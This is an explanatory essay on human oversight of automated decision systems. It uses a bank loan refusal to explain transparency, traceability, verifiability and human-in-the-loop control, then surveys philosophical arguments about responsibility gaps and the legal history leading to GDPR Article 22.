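# Human Oversight of Automated Decision Systems: Transparency, Traceability, Verifiability and Human Responsibility

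## How an automated decision is made, and what transparency, traceability and verifiability mean

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or situation, or produces a forecast or recommendation that someone uses to make one. Banks use such systems to grant credit, employers to sort job applications, hospitals to support diagnoses and public authorities to work out who qualifies for a benefit. Many use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past cases. Others apply rules that a programmer wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, counts both kinds as automated decision systems in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

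*Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability* (Hauer, Krafft and Zweig, 2023) reports that most of these systems compute a number that a person then interprets. Some also act on the number. The paper's example is MIDAS, which flagged people for possible benefit fraud and automatically triggered letters to them. Many cases fall between these two, where a person formally makes the decision but the software carries out most of the steps leading to it.

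Lawmakers and regulators usually respond by asking for human oversight, meaning that people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it. They also ask for transparency, traceability and verifiability. These terms are easier to define with an example.

### A refused loan

An applicant asks a bank for a loan. The bank's model forecasts a 12% chance that the applicant will default (fail to repay), and the bank refuses anyone above 10%. A clerk confirms the refusal and the bank sends a letter. This process involves a forecast, a threshold and a decision, which people treat as one thing when they say "the algorithm said no".

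The model forecasts a 12% chance of default by comparing the applicant's details with the records of earlier borrowers. If the model is well calibrated, about 12 of every 100 applicants with this forecast will default, but nobody can tell beforehand whether this applicant will be one of them. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, contrast this with picture recognition, where the photograph already shows either a dog or a cat and anyone can check. Because even the best model leaves future repayment uncertain, they want the model to supply a probability instead of a plain yes or no. A model tuned to make as many correct guesses as possible would label everyone below a 50% chance of default "will repay", and a bank that followed the labels would lend to people with a 40% chance of defaulting.

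Even the definition of default involves human choice. Lenders typically treat a customer as defaulting after three months in arrears, though four months might work better in a different economy. The statistician David Hand gives this example, and *Comment*, a published reply to Hand on credit scoring, adds that only a bold modeller would call such choices uniquely correct.

The threshold is the 10%, and no quantity of data about borrowers will produce it. Somebody has to say how bad a default is compared with a good loan. Suppose that a repaid loan earns the bank 1,000 euros and a default costs it 9,000. At a 10% chance of default, the expected gain (90% of 1,000) and the expected loss (10% of 9,000) both come to 900 euros, and the bank breaks even. At 12% the expected gain is 880 euros and the expected loss 1,080, so the bank would lose 200 euros on the average loan of this kind. Scantamburlo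 and colleagues derive the general rule. Write *d* for the probability of default, *G* for the gain on a repaid loan, *L* for the loss on a default and *A* for what the money would earn in another line of business. A bank that wants the highest expected profit lends when

*d* < (*G* − *A*) / (*G* + *L*)

With *A* at zero, that gives a limit of 1,000 / 10,000, or 10%. If the money could earn 100 euros elsewhere, the limit drops to 9%. If the bank instead charges more interest and makes 1,500 euros on a good loan, the limit rises to 14.3%. The forecast is 12% in all three cases, so our applicant gets the money only in the third (assuming that the higher interest does not itself cause more defaults).

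A bank could also weigh things other than profit. With a limit of 10%, among applicants right at the limit, it turns away nine people who would have repaid for every defaulter it avoids. A doctor who operates at a 5% probability of cancer likewise accepts up to 19 false positives for each true positive, according to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024). The paper argues that the threshold should be set for medical reasons, because a common statistical method for choosing the "best" threshold assumes that missing a tumour and raising a false alarm are equally bad. The bank's formula leaves out what an applicant loses by being refused unless somebody at the bank includes it. The same is true of fairness between groups, such as men and women. A system that treats two groups fairly at one threshold may not do so at another, and researchers have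 several definitions of "fairly", many of them mathematically incompatible.

Organisations often apply one conventional threshold to everyone. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, list credit scoring among the fields where this problem arises. They find that a threshold that would be ideal if the model were correct can be a poor choice if it is not. Choosing the threshold is therefore separate from making the forecast, but whoever chooses it should know how good the forecast is.

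The decision is the refusal, which is the first step that affects the applicant. People can check a forecast for accuracy, but they have to judge a refusal by its purpose and consequences. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) therefore treats evaluating a predictor and authorising a lending policy built on it as different acts. A bank also finds out whether a customer would repay only if it makes the loan, so its mistaken refusals do not show up in its losses.

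The separation is less clear in practice than in theory. If the clerk confirms every case above the threshold, the forecast and the threshold together determine the outcome. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Baum and Laux (2026) mention this ruling in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* but leave the legal question open.

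### The people who act before the clerk

The clerk may be the only person the applicant ever deals with, and has probably had less influence on the outcome than anyone else involved. The organisation that makes a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. A bank that buys its model from a software company is a deployer only, while a bank with its own data-science department may be both. Hauer and colleagues divide the work into eight phases, from requirements to evaluation in use, with possibly different people in each. Fitted to the loan, and with the threshold as a step of its own, the chain looks roughly like this:

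| Stage | Who acts | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Product manager at the bank | What the system is for, and what counts as a default |
| Data | Data staff at the provider | Which past loans the model learns from, and how to clean the records |
| Model | Designer or data scientist at the provider | The learning method, and the measure of a good forecast |
| Testing | Testers at the provider, sometimes also at the bank | How accurate is accurate enough, and for which applicants |
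| Threshold | Credit-risk manager at the bank | The 10% limit |
| Use | Clerk | Whether to confirm the refusal or depart from it |
| Evaluation | Supervisor or compliance officer at the bank | Whether the system still works, and whether to change or stop it |

Scantamburlo and colleagues reduce this to two roles, a modeller and a decision-maker, and ask what each must provide to the other. The decision-maker has to say what to forecast and, if fairness between groups matters, which groups. The modeller has to provide the model, evidence of how well it performs, and a way of converting its scores into real probabilities, separately for each group where fairness is at stake. They place responsibility for a fair decision on the decision-maker, but a credit-risk manager who receives only a score cannot meet that responsibility. The clerk is in an even worse position, because if the data staff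 labelled some repaid loans as defaults, the 12% is wrong and nothing on the clerk's screen will show it.

### What the applicant could ask

Official texts use the words transparency and traceability loosely. *Algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2025), published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says that algorithmic transparency has no universally accepted definition. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats traceability as part of transparency. Its Recital 27, quoted in *Transparency Obligations*, defines transparency partly as "appropriate traceability and explainability". The two are worth distinguishing because a bank, for example, can provide one and withhold the other.

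**Transparency** means that the people concerned can learn that a system is in use, how it works and why it gave a particular result. The applicant could ask whether a computer model played a part in the refusal, and what in the application put them above the limit. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* covers both disclosure that AI is in use and information that would let a person challenge the result. It does not generally extend to source code, which few applicants could use.

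How transparent a system is depends on who receives the information. Under Recital 72 of the AI Act, providers should design high-risk systems so that deployers can understand how they work. In the loan case, the deployer is the bank, so a provider could document its model thoroughly for the bank's risk department while the applicant learns nothing about it. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, uses "transparency" both for understanding why a model behaved as it did in a particular case and for a process that is open to inspection.

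**Traceability** means that records allow someone to reconstruct a decision afterwards, including who did what. A court could ask which version of the model, which data and which limit produced a refusal, and who confirmed it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar definition, in which an outcome can be traced back to design choices, data and responsible parties. Engineers had the idea long before machine learning. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) collects several standards, including one from the US standards agency NIST that requires security-relevant actions to be traceable to the entity on whose behalf they were taken.

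There is less agreement on how far back the records should reach. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) argues that they should cover how people built the system and for what purpose, as well as what it did. Singh, Cobbe and Norval, whose work *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises, also want to follow the data across organisations, which they call "decision provenance". For a loan, that could mean tracing an income figure past the bank to the credit agency that supplied it.

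**Verifiability** means that someone other than the operator can check whether claims about the system or a decision are true. The applicant's lawyer could ask whether an expert who does not work for the bank can confirm that the limit was 10%, and that people with a 12% forecast really default about 12% of the time. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements on which people can bring evidence and arguments to bear. Verifiability in this sense is a matter of degree and falls well short of mathematical proof. They worried that outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer's conduct matches its stated principles. One remedy is to let outsiders test the system. Hauer and colleagues describe how a third party can feed a system made-up cases with known answers and compare the results with the operator's claims.

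A bank could keep a complete log of every refusal, including the model version, data, limit and clerk's name, but show it to nobody outside the bank. Its decisions would be traceable, but the applicant would learn nothing and no outsider could check them. A bank could also publish a limit of 15% on its website while its software still used 10%. Our applicant, at 12%, would be within the published limit but still be refused, and could not find out why unless someone independent could compare the website with the running system.

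A bank's claims about its model can also be verifiable without the model being transparent to the applicant. A regulator's expert, sworn to secrecy, might send thousands of invented applications through the model and confirm everything the bank says about it. Traceability can be missing too, if a bank explains its rule honestly and opens its system to testers but keeps no record of individual cases. A year later, a court could establish how the system behaves today, but not what happened to a particular applicant.

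### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must act before each decision takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that decides by itself, and can intervene. Baum and Laux call the first a gate and the second a switch. The clerk in the example is in the loop because the clerk must confirm each refusal before it goes out.

That would no longer be true if the software sent each refusal after 24 hours unless the clerk objected. The clerk's working day might look much the same, but if the clerk fell ill, the refusals would keep going out instead of piling up on the desk. An older ten-step scale of automation treats approval and veto as neighbouring steps, and Baum and Laux argue that this hides a difference in kind.

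The label always applies to a particular process. If the bank sends approvals out automatically and refers only refusals to the clerk, the clerk is in the loop only for refusals. Under either arrangement, the clerk has no part in setting the 10% limit. People on the loop differ in when they can act. A supervisor who watches a live dashboard can intervene in time to help the current applicant, while one who reads the logs every Friday can only change what happens to later applicants. Baum and Laux also count as on the loop a person who sets limits in advance and revises them with experience, which would describe a diligent credit-risk manager.

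Neither position guarantees that a person actually considers the decision. A clerk who clicks "confirm" four hundred times a day is in the loop, yet the refusals may still be solely automated decisions, meaning decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people formally take under the influence of a system's recommendation. One cause of quasi-automation is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Another is that the clerk may lack the authority to override the system, meaning to depart from its output. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore asks whether the operator's task description explicitly includes overriding, and whether the organisation records and analyses every override.

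Writers disagree about how much of this counts as oversight. Baum and Laux reserve "human oversight" for people on the loop who have the preparation and the means to intervene, so a clerk who routinely confirms outputs would have to step outside that routine to count as an overseer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the task among several people: an operator who monitors single outputs, an expert for borderline cases, developers who study the system over time and a compliance officer. The broader usage fits most laws and policies better, but the narrower one is useful because it makes clear that a required click is very little proof of oversight.

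### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the refusal was a mistake. Who is responsible for it can depend on which of at least four meanings of "responsible" we use.

Causing the refusal is the weakest kind of responsibility for it. The clerk, the credit-risk manager, the data scientist and the model all caused it, in the sense that it would not have taken effect without them. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, which usually depends on what a person knew and could have done. A clerk with thirty seconds per file and no view of the underlying data may deserve very little blame. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI* holds that statistical models and hardware are not morally responsible in the sense that human beings are.

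Legal liability means having to bear legal consequences, such as paying compensation. The law can place it on the bank even if no employee did anything blameworthy. Having to give an account is a separate obligation. Hauer and colleagues follow the political scientist Mark Bovens, who says an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a consumer group. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. For the 10% limit, the obvious person to give the account is the credit-risk manager, who may be neither to blame nor personally liable.

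The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* notes that accountability, responsibility and liability are closely related and shift in meaning between languages. Here, responsibility means having to answer for a decision and possibly facing blame or liability for it. Causing an outcome does not by itself make someone responsible. A responsibility gap is a harm that a system causes and for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The loan case could contain one if everyone in the chain did a reasonable job and the refusal was still wrong. Alternatively, someone in the chain may be responsible, but the bank's records are too poor to show who.

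People disagree about whether a person must stay responsible for decisions like this one, and about whether a person like the clerk helps. Some argue that only a human can answer for a decision, because a machine cannot take blame or owe anybody reasons. Others argue on the basis of rights that the law should guarantee that a human will decide or intervene. Critics of both positions reply that human review gives false assurance, because reviewers miss the errors they are there to catch and their presence makes a bad system look safe. Some also hold that a tested system should decide alone wherever the evidence shows that it decides better than people do with or without its help.

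## The case that only a human can answer for a decision

The argument has three steps:

1. A serious decision about a person needs someone who can give reasons for it, take the blame if it was wrong, make amends and act differently next time.
2. A computer system can do none of these things.
3. A human being must therefore hold the decision.

If the applicant in the loan example asks why the bank refused, the model can produce a list of the factors that raised the forecast to 12%. The list explains how the model arrived at that number, but it doesn't justify turning people away at 10%. If the refusal was a mistake, it would make little sense to resent the model, and the model has no money to compensate anyone. The data staff could retrain it on corrected records, but then they would be the ones who had learned from the mistake.

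The word "hold" in the third step could mean that a person must make or confirm every decision, as the clerk does, or only that some person must answer for the system that makes the decisions. People who accept the first two steps disagree about which of these follows.

### Weizenbaum and the IBM slide

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, gave an early version of the argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was dismayed when some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated treatment. In the book, he distinguished calculation, which a programmer can hand to a machine, from judgment, which draws on having lived a human life. Weizenbaum held that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, including a judge's, even if computers could do them. He also complained that institutions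 had come to rely on programs so large that nobody understood them, which left nobody able to answer for the results.

The first of these objections would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes, so a better machine would not resolve it. But better documentation or a simpler program could resolve the complaint about programs that nobody understands.

The best-known version of the argument is a single page of IBM training material, apparently from 1979. It reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must never make a management decision. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports that a Twitter user probably first posted the image in February 2017, after someone found the page among their father's work papers. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archivist searched the collection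 several times without finding it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The main evidence for the date and the link to IBM is therefore the account of the person who posted the image.

The page gives little argument for moving from accountability to decision-making. A credit-risk manager who sets a limit of 10% and lets software apply it has arguably made the management decision already, and the bank can hold that manager accountable for it.

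### The responsibility gap

Both versions assume that a person could answer for a decision when a computer cannot. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) argues that sometimes no person can. Its premise is that people can fairly be held responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who had control. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

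Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but Matthias thinks this does not settle who is responsible for a particular failure. Holding anybody responsible would be unfair, because nobody had enough control.

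The loan refusal fits this pattern only in part. If the bank's model stays fixed between updates, the staff can test it and learn roughly how often it will be wrong. The credit-risk manager who chooses 10% accepts in advance that the bank will turn away people who would have repaid, and it seems right that the manager should answer for that choice. A kind of error that no test could have revealed comes closer to a gap in responsibility.

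In a footnote, Matthias dismisses the idea that a human should check each output. The example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to verify every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Matthias also thinks that modern societies cannot do without learning machines, and that morality and law will have to adapt.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow drew a harsher conclusion about weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms and want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers who could stand trial:

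- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could choose wrong targets. Even if they did not, blaming them for the choices of a truly autonomous machine would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commanding officer took a risk, as a gunner does whose shells may land in the wrong place. But the more freely the machine chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for the choice.
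- The machine is no better a candidate, because it is hard to imagine what punishing it would involve.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. Enemies are owed at least that much respect, and their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He therefore concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon if typically nobody can answer for the deaths it causes.

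Sparrow concedes that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But combat is becoming too fast for human reactions, and the enemy can attack the radio link to the operator, so armed forces will be under pressure to drop the requirement. Human approval also leaves part of the problem unsolved. A fighter pilot may decide to fire because a computer has labelled an aircraft on the screen as hostile, and someone still has to answer for that label. The clerk who confirms a refusal because the screen shows 12% is in much the same position.

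How far Sparrow's trilemma applies beyond weapons depends on what "autonomous" means. It applies only to machines that act on goals of their own. When a model produces a number and software compares it with a limit that a manager chose, the model is more like an artillery shell, and Sparrow agrees that whoever decides to fire a shell is responsible for where it lands.

### People who want someone to blame

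Victims of an automated decision may want compensation, punishment or both. John Danaher's 2016 paper *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* separates the two. The law can secure compensation without finding anyone at fault, for example through an insurance fund or by making manufacturers pay for any harm their machines cause. Finding someone who deserves punishment is harder. Danaher cites experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms, even when this leaves the punishers worse off, and match the punishment to how blameworthy the person was. But punishment is deserved only for intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and a programmer who could not foresee what a robot would learn to do is guilty of none of these. In a large team, any remaining blame may be divided among so many people that no one's share matches the harm.

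As a result, the public wants someone to blame even when nobody deserves it. Danaher warns that this can lead to scapegoating, though he does not object to robots on this ground. The easiest person to blame is often an operator who had little control over the outcome.

People may blame a machine for a decision, but that does not make the machine guilty. Danaher reports a study by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy, and less responsible when it explained what it was doing. A manufacturer could exploit these reactions by building robots that draw blame away from the company.

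An applicant whom a bank wrongly refused probably cares more about getting the loan than about having someone to blame. The desire for retribution probably matters more when a system falsely accuses someone of fraud.

### Someone who could stand in your place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) object to automated judgment even when its decisions are correct. They argue from democratic equality that people who judge should be open to the same kind of judgment, so that judge and judged could always change places. They do not rely on the usual defence of human judges, that they catch errors machines miss, because they expect it to weaken as machines improve. Their main example is the criminal jury, where a juror can look at the defendant and think that it might have been them, while a machine could not be in the defendant's position.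 They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors once it also tries robots as defendants.

In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that role-reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversal is valuable because it serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. If so, a democracy could need role-reversal from human judges but not from AI judges. They disagree over whether judgment by an equal is valuable in itself, which measuring accuracy would not settle.

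Unlike the model, the clerk at the bank could apply for a loan one day. But a clerk who is not allowed to depart from the 10% limit cannot show mercy either, so the argument supports a human with discretion much more than one who only clicks "confirm". The argument also fits a court better than a bank, since a lender does not judge its customers in the name of their fellow citizens.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, makes a related argument about dignity in war, based on the claim that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect, in a way that accepted weapons do not. A published reply with almost the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls this difference illusory. One could similarly argue that a loan clerk who reads a refusal off a printed points table shows the applicant no more respect than software does.

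### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV makes the argument in religious terms in *Magnifica Humanitas*, a May 2026 encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching), and applies it to credit as well as war. In paragraph 99, which covers most of the argument's second step, he writes that AI systems have no body, experience or moral conscience, and do not "bear responsibility for consequences". He describes their learning as statistical adaptation and contrasts it with how a person grows through mistakes and forgiveness.

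Paragraph 102 lists employment, credit, access to public services and reputation as matters that people might hand over entirely to systems without compassion, mercy or the hope that a person can change. In the loan case, any hope that this applicant will do better than similar borrowers did has to come from outside the model.

Leo XIV argues that when an algorithm selects who is worthy and nobody bears responsibility for the selection, the exclusion looks neutral and is therefore difficult to object to (103). Since every tool embodies choices about what to measure and what to ignore, he writes, people must examine its design as well as whether it is used well (104). Responsibility has to be clear at every stage, from those who design a system to those who rely on it for a concrete decision. Someone identifiable must justify and monitor decisions and, where necessary, challenge them and remedy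 the harm (105). Paragraph 105 does not require a person to make each credit decision, and a reader could accept it without sharing the theology behind it.

Leo XIV is stricter on weapons. Paragraph 198 forbids entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems, because moral judgment involves conscience and recognising the other as a person. Under paragraph 199, those who design, train, authorise and employ the technology must answer for their decisions, and the chain of responsibility must be identifiable and verifiable. Paragraph 200 adds that any system used in war must allow people to reconstruct how a decision was made, so that "the machine" is not blamed for it. Lethal force must also stay under effective, self-aware and responsible human control.

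These paragraphs call for traceability and verifiability in addition to a human decision-maker. The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops' summary, *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), keeps the clear chain of responsibility but leaves out the reconstruction of decisions. This omission matters because a list of responsible officers drawn up before an attack does not show what any of them did during it.

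### Tracking and tracing

Demanding responsible control or naming an officer does not explain what control consists of. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments endorsed the phrase, but engineers had no clear idea what to build. The paper argues that being in the loop is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on affects the outcome without controlling it.

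Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, under which people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees a stranger in trouble outside may recognise the reason to help but be unable to leave the house. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to people and software taken together.

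**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. A good track record is not enough, because the system must also respond correctly if the facts change. For example, one program learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

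The bank's reason for refusing people is that they may not repay. Suppose its model relies heavily on postcodes because earlier defaults happened to cluster in one district. If our applicant moved across the street, with the same income and debts, the forecast would drop from 12% to 8% and the bank would lend. The refusal would then have depended on the applicant's address, even if the model's forecasts were good on average. The limit can cause the same problem if the bank starts to charge more interest and nobody raises the 10% in the software. The system will then refuse people to whom the bank has good reason to lend.

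The reasons can be those of designers, managers or legislators, not only the clerk's, so a law against discrimination may matter as much as the bank's profit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition may still disagree about which reasons are relevant, and therefore about whether a system meets it.

**Tracing** means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having started to drink. Responsibility can therefore lie with someone who acted much earlier than the clerk.

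The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the data scientist knows the model is unreliable for people who recently arrived in the country, but assumes the credit-risk manager will allow for this. The manager knows they are responsible for the refusals, but believes the forecasts are equally good for everyone. Neither meets the condition, and adding a clerk who knows less than either of them does not help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and call it a responsibility gap. The bank could close its gap by having the data scientist explain the model's weaknesses to the manager before the manager approves the limit.

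Meeting both conditions does not make a decision good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in full control, and so is a manager who deliberately sets an unfair limit. In such cases it is at least clear who is to blame. The definition is less clear about how much understanding a person needs. A bank could claim that almost any manager who had attended a training course was "in a position to understand" the model, and the two conditions alone would not be enough to refute that claim.

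### Whether there is a gap at all

Several philosophers think that ordinary ideas of responsibility are adequate for these cases. In *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (2017), Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer say that a real responsibility gap exists only when it seems fitting to hold someone accountable for a harm, but either nobody is a fitting candidate or those who are deserve less blame than the harm warrants. They doubt that learning machines create such gaps, because someone who releases a machine knowing that it is unpredictable is responsible for taking the risk. If nobody could have known, the harm was an accident for which no one should be blamed.

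Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, even in war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. However, a harm that keeps happening becomes foreseeable. A bank might call one strange refusal an accident, but after the hundredth, whoever kept the system running would struggle to claim they didn't know about the problem.

Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), disputes the assumption that commanders lack control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. A commander can have the relevant kind of control by giving or withholding an order, much as with human subordinates, without directing each step. The credit-risk manager has this kind of control over every refusal above 10%, including those in files the manager never sees. The remaining gap is in how much blame someone deserves. An officer who recklessly sends out an unpredictable weapon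 deserves blame, but perhaps less than one who orders a massacre, and Danaher's point about thinly spread blame applies to this shortfall.

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), treats responsibility as a flexible set of practices, some of which could extend to machines. Where blame is out of place, people can still demand an explanation or a correction. This works well enough for a loan refusal that a bank can reverse. It does less for someone who wants an apology, since a model feels no regret when it is corrected. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and rejects the in-principle case against autonomous weapons, on the ground that Sparrow's argument and others like it rest on an incoherent assumption.

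Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in war, but think that a person of high enough standing could volunteer to accept responsibility in advance, as a "blank check", for whatever the machines do. Such a person could explain what happened, resign or pay compensation, but it is less clear whether they would deserve blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that assigning legal responsibility to people who lack the relevant control may be unfair and difficult to enforce in court.

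### Whether an organisation can answer

Another problem with inferring "a human" from "not a computer" is that the bank itself might be able to answer for the decision. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation with suitable procedures can form judgments, act on them and be responsible in its own right. A bank can explain a refusal, compensate the applicant and change its policy. It is better placed than the clerk to do all three, and it can still do them after the clerk has left.

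Danaher doubts that this satisfies the wish to see someone punished. Criminal penalties for companies are usually fines or dissolution, and after the 2008 financial crisis the public loudly demanded that individual bankers be punished too. Those demands are evidence of what people want, but people could be wrong to want it. A more practical difficulty is that an organisation acts only through its members. If the bank has not decided which of them explains refusals and which can reverse them, holding the bank responsible may mean that the applicant's letter is passed from one employee to another.

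Companies could adopt a version of the military's command responsibility, under which superiors answer for what their troops do. Senior managers would then answer for the systems their company releases. Danaher argues that if this rule is clear in advance, it is fairer to hold managers to it, and they have a motive to be cautious and to build in a way to switch the system off. But the rule can still clash with intuitions about who deserves blame. Organisational responsibility therefore seems better suited to securing compensation and reform than to assigning guilt.

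### Each decision, or the system

Weizenbaum's view and the role-reversal argument require a human to judge the individual case, at least in the matters they reserve for people, because both hold that the human act of judging has value in itself. The arguments from responsibility require less. Someone who understands the system, controls its use and accepts the blame for it can satisfy most of them without reviewing individual cases.

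Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with critics of autonomous weapons such as Peter Asaro, who want an operator to approve each attack shortly before it happens. They argue that commanders can keep control without approving each attack if they understand the weapon and use it only where it behaves as they intend, but they doubt that current military procedures ensure this. Answering for a system can be harder than approving its outputs one by one. A general would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off in time.

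Someone who answers for the system as a whole may still be unable to answer an individual's objection. The credit-risk manager can defend the 10% limit to our applicant, but may not know whether the income figure in the file was correct. Somebody has to be able to reopen the case, with records that show what happened and the authority to reverse the decision. That person has to be available when the applicant objects, but does not have to take part in every refusal. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, provides for something close to this for some automated decisions.

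Reopening a case helps only while the harm can still be corrected. An applicant who gets the loan three months late may have lost the house but can look for another, whereas nobody can reverse a mistaken air strike. This is the best reason for Leo XIV's separate rule on irreversible decisions, and for wanting a human to decide beforehand in such cases. That person would still need enough time and independent information to refuse. Without both, they would be in no better position than Sparrow's pilot, who fires because of a mark on a screen.

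## The legal view: a human must decide, or be able to intervene

Lawmakers have taken two approaches to human oversight. The first, which is the GDPR's starting point, makes a person part of the decision, so a bank may not refuse a loan until somebody has considered the case. The second, which is roughly the approach of the EU's AI Act, lets the system decide but requires that people can monitor, correct and stop it.

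Both laws can apply to the same loan, and a bank that complies with one may still break the other.

The legal case for human involvement is less philosophical than the arguments about responsibility. When the European Commission first proposed EU-wide data protection rules in 1990, it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. Its revised proposal of 1992 added that a computer's output looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abandon their own responsibility. Putting a person somewhere in the process does not resolve this concern, because it is partly about how people treat the output.

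### From a French law of 1978 to the GDPR

France passed its data protection law in January 1978, after a public outcry over SAFARI, a government plan to link the files that different authorities held on each citizen. Under Article 2, a court could not base a decision that assessed someone's behaviour even partly on an automated profile of that person. Public authorities and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for their decision. A bank could therefore consult a computer's score as long as it also considered something else. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

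Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive made a similar rule into an individual right. It covered decisions with legal or significant effects that were based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate a person, such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. It made exceptions for decisions authorised by law and for contracts. Under the contract exception, for example, a bank could approve a loan automatically without safeguards, but to refuse one automatically it needed safeguards such as a chance for the applicant to give their point of view.

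The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. Recital 71 mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
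- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. Other articles of the GDPR entitle people to information about the logic behind the decision.

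Under the GDPR, then, a human takes part in the decision by default, but where an exception applies, the machine may decide and a human has to be available to intervene afterwards. This makes the word "necessary" very important to a bank. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. They accepted, however, that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to draw up a shortlist.

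The right to request human intervention also helps only people who know they have it. In a survey that the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had this right, according to the marketing trade publication PPC Land (2026).

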